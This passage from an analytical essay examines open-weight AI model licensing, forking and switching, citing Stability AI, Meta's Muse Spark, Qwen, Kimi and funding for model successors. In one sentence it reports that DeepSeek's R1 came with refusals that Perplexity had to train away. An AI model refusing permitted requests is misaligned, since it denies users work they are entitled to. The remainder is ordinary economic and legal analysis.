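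The burden is limited because the modifier's duties cover only the modification. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, adds that the threshold never applies to the original developer, whose further training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Someone who keeps an unmodified copy can become a provider only if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and they build the model into a system sold there.

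The rule of thumb is still only indicative, but the EU's AI Office can now enforce the duties behind it. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Stability AI gives way

A developer's licence may stop people from forking a model, even though European law does not. In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Commercial users had to pay, and the $20-a-month licence for small creators allowed only 6,000 images a month. People also feared that Stability, or any future owner of the company, could make them delete their fine-tunes if they stopped paying.

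Many users refused to build on Stable Diffusion 3 and kept using older versions. Civitai, the main site for sharing image models and adapters, temporarily banned anything based on the model because its licence was unclear. The model also drew human bodies badly, and pictures of mangled people lying on grass spread quickly.

Stability revised the licence on 5 July, 23 days after the release. It made commercial use free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue, dropped the limit on images, and promised that users who followed the rules would never have to delete their fine-tunes. It also admitted that the model had fallen short of the community's expectations.

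Stability gave way to its users more clearly than any other model developer has, probably because outsiders did much of the work, as they had for Redis. People chose Stable Diffusion partly for the thousands of adapters that others had made, and a new version would have had few without Civitai. Stability was also short of money and had lost its chief executive that spring, so it could not easily wait. The new version also produced bad pictures, so it is hard to say how much objections to the licence alone would have achieved.

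### Moonshot, Alibaba and the large hosts

Later licence changes met much less resistance. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a more restrictive licence than K2's. RedMonk notes that K2's licence was not truly open source either, despite its MIT label. Users could stay on the older models under the older terms or move to another developer, but nobody is known to have organised a rival continuation of K2. RedMonk's account, written about a month after the launch, mentions no loosening of the new terms.

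Alibaba first kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed, then released a version with 27 billion weights under the Apache licence and one with 2.4 trillion under terms that restrict commercial use. Users can do what they like with the smaller model, which is about a ninetieth the size of the larger one, and it was enough for most of them. In *The ATOM Report*, models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of tracked downloads, and six small Qwen3 models account for much of Qwen's lead. The companies with reason to object were those that wanted to sell access to the largest model, and they compete with Alibaba in cloud computing.

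Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open similarly target companies that sell the model as a hosted service. Developers may adapt the model or ship it inside their own software for free (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). A company that sells hosted access needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in a year. Meta also bars military and critical-infrastructure uses.

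Cloud providers backed the forks of Elasticsearch and Redis, but they might not back a fork of Muse Spark Open. Few people can run a model with 816 billion weights themselves, so a fork needs large hosts to reach most of its users, and Meta can refuse those hosts permission.

It is unclear how far such licences bind anyone because, as RedMonk points out, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a licence based on copyright may have little force against somebody who never agreed to it. That would help developers of a fork avoid Meta's terms, but it would also undermine a copyleft licence that required companies to share their improvements. A business planning to spend millions on a fork is unlikely to risk the money on an unsettled legal question.

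A fork may not be able to rely on the terms under which an older model was released. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the Llama licence as an example of restrictive terms that Meta can explicitly revoke. A fork of Redis could rely on the BSD licence of the last open version, while a company that built on Llama has a weaker guarantee. Models under Apache or MIT terms, including DeepSeek's R1, do not have this problem.

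### Meta closes and reopens

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, unlike its Llama family. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the Muse family would include new open-source models. Many developers saw the change as a loss. Osmani, a software engineer who collected their reactions, understood Meta's decision but hoped the company would reconsider.

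Users could still run every Llama model they had downloaded. A group with enough money could have trained Llama further, as Nvidia had done with Llama 3.1, but nobody built a Llama 5 from it in Meta's place. Most people had moved to other developers' models by then.

Meta eventually published weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In September Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 190 days after the first closed version of Muse Spark.

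Meta released the weights of version 1.2, with extra safety training. By then it already had version 1.3 and had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance. RedMonk finds that American developers often take a hundred days or more to release weights, if they release them at all, while Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days. An outsider who forks a late release starts a version or two behind the developer.

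Competition seems a likelier cause of this than protest. Chinese companies were publishing strong models that anyone could download, and Meta advertised its own as the most capable from the United States. Protest is unlikely to explain much, since Zuckerberg had promised open models on the day Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed one. However, according to RedMonk, Meta had also described Muse Spark itself as unsuitable for open release, and it later released the model anyway.

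### People who leave with the recipe

Robin Rombach and other researchers behind Stable Diffusion made the most successful break from a model developer, and they did so without using its weights. They left Stability in 2024, raised $31 million and founded Black Forest Labs. They released an image model called FLUX.1 on 1 August, less than a month after Stability revised its licence, and many of Stable Diffusion's users moved to it.

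Rombach's group was rather like LibreOffice's founders, who also knew their product from the inside. But LibreOffice needed OpenOffice's code, whereas Rombach's group trained a new model. The group took with it knowledge of how to collect data, design a model and keep a long training run stable. Anthropic's founders had done much the same when they left OpenAI, which never published GPT-3's weights. The threat that a team may leave restrains both closed and open developers, so little of that restraint comes from openness.

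Outsiders cannot easily learn how a model was developed from the finished model. OpenTofu's developers could learn Terraform from its code, but someone who studies the weights of Muse Spark Open will not find out which data Meta rejected or which experiments failed. Public projects such as Marin are better training for future forkers because they publish their mistakes.

Software forks usually have to give up the steward's name, but model forks can be required to keep the original developer's branding. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires people who publish a derivative to begin its name with "Llama", and products built on Muse Spark Open have to display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. People who fork a model under these terms have to advertise the developer they are trying to leave, and they still have to persuade users that their fork will be around next year.

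### Switching to another developer

Users of open models may rarely fork because switching to another model is easier. A company that relies on Elasticsearch would have to rewrite much of its software to use an unrelated search engine. But a company that pays a host to run a model can often switch by changing the model's name in one line of code, because most hosts accept requests in the same format. The alternatives are also close in quality. On a coding test that Riley reports, Kimi K3 scored 85, and GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also beat Meta's Muse Spark Open, which scored 76.4.

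Llama's decline shows how quickly people switch models. The figures below come from *The ATOM Report*, except the download shares, which are calculated from its totals for the two model families.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) | Qwen, 69% |
| Share of open-model text served through OpenRouter | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) | DeepSeek, 31.1%, and Xiaomi, 27.2% (January 2026) |
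| Share of Llama and Qwen downloads combined | 50% (all downloads to September 2025) | 20% (September 2025 to March 2026) | Qwen, 80% |

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many hosts. Its data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model was in the top ten. OpenRouter's users, who had only to change a model's name to switch, left Llama within months. Downloads fell much more slowly. Llama models were still downloaded 152 million times in the last six months of the data, some surely by automated programs that nobody had updated. Users can move to a new model just as fast. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model text by January.

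For users unhappy with a model's quality or price, then, switching to another model is a better remedy than a fork. Nobody has to raise money or learn an unfamiliar codebase, and a developer whose models fall behind loses its users. Meta responded to losing users by reorganising its AI research and building a much stronger model.

Easy switching is weaker as a check on how developers behave. Llama's users left because other models were better, and most had gone before Meta closed any of its models, so Meta had few users left to offend. Under the earlier inequality, an unpopular decision is worthwhile if G > pL. Easy switching raises p, the chance that users leave, but L, the loss when they go, is often small for an open-weight developer because downloaders pay nothing and send back no patches to the weights. Stability, by contrast, stood to lose a great deal because it depended on other people's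 adapters.

Switchers also have to accept the decisions of a new developer who has made them no promises. Somebody who left Llama for DeepSeek's R1 got better reasoning, but also got the refusals that Perplexity had to train away, and had to abandon or redo their old fine-tunes. Switching replaces both the product and its steward, whereas a fork replaces only the steward.

### If several developers close at once

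Switching works only while another developer publishes good weights. In February 2026, people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice the combined total for the next eight major developers. If Alibaba stopped publishing, most people who build on open models would have to switch to another developer's models.

They could probably manage that, because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and several American companies would remain. The greater danger is that many of them stop together. Suppose there are five good open-weight developers and each has a 20% chance of closing in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five close is

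0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. Now add a 5% chance of some event that would make all five close. The risk of losing everything is then at least 5%, more than 150 times as high. The numbers are invented, but the result depends mostly on the shared cause.

A change in Chinese policy could affect all Chinese developers, who accounted for 70% of new derivatives in early 2026. American policy could also affect them. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week, according to RedMonk. The signatories had been able to switch freely between developers, but a threat to most of those developers at once led them to protest together, which Hirschman called voice.

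If every developer stopped releasing open weights, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. RedMonk thinks the best open models now match the closed models that changed the software industry in late 2025, and that for many tasks the newest closed models are not meaningfully better. If so, Kimi K3 would stay useful for years without updates. But its knowledge would stop at its training date, and someone would have to train it further to fix any newly discovered fault. Eventually its users would want a successor, and they would have to find someone to pay for it.

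### Who would pay for a successor

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, doubts that open-source habits can sustain a fork of a model developer. Artzi argues that open-source software depends on contributed labour. Engineers can donate their time, valuable as it is, but training a model also takes hardware and energy that someone has to buy. The full cost may be even higher than it looks. If Chinese developers trained their models on the answers of American closed models, as some American companies allege, then the closed developers have paid part of the cost. Artzi notes that others doubt the allegation.

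Companies pay for most of the work on the Linux kernel, so software can depend on corporate money too. A more important difference than who pays may be that people can contribute to software in small pieces. A week's work on a driver is useful even if nobody else contributes that week, but a thousandth of a training run doesn't produce a useful model. A fork of a model needs nearly all its money at the start, before anyone knows whether the result will be good.

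Others expect somebody to pay because open models serve their interests:

- Nvidia sells more processors when many organisations train and run models. Artzi adds that a market of many smaller developers suits it, since none would be strong enough to design its own chips.
- IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, and Alibaba and Google use models to attract customers to their cloud services.
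- China supports its developers through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI fund, by RedMonk's account.
- The US Department of Energy is building an open model of roughly a trillion weights, Genesis-Science-1, with its national laboratories and the company Arcee, as OpenMDW (2026) reports.

Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for running and post-training open models as well as pretraining them. They cite GPS, the internet and the physics laboratory CERN to answer the objection that public projects are slow and easily captured. Those projects succeeded, but a telescope or particle accelerator stays useful for decades and a leading language model for perhaps a year, so a public body would have to win funding again for each generation of models.

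Their own figures also show that funding a model does not bring it users. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2 7B. Public money might change this if it paid for better models and free access to them. Sweden had a narrower aim when it trained GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. A fork with such an aim does not have to beat Meta at everything.

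There is therefore a fair chance that somebody will keep paying for open models of some kind, but those funders would not necessarily pay for a fork when a particular developer treats its users badly. Nvidia would have no obvious reason to continue Kimi K2 if Moonshot changed its licence, and the Department of Energy wants a model for science. Amazon, by contrast, paid for OpenSearch because its customers were already running Elasticsearch. The closest equivalents for open models are hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks, which sell access to other developers' weights and would have little to sell without them. They could probably afford one run like Marin's, at about $5 million of computing, but to keep up with developers that spend billions, they would have to pay for a larger one every year.
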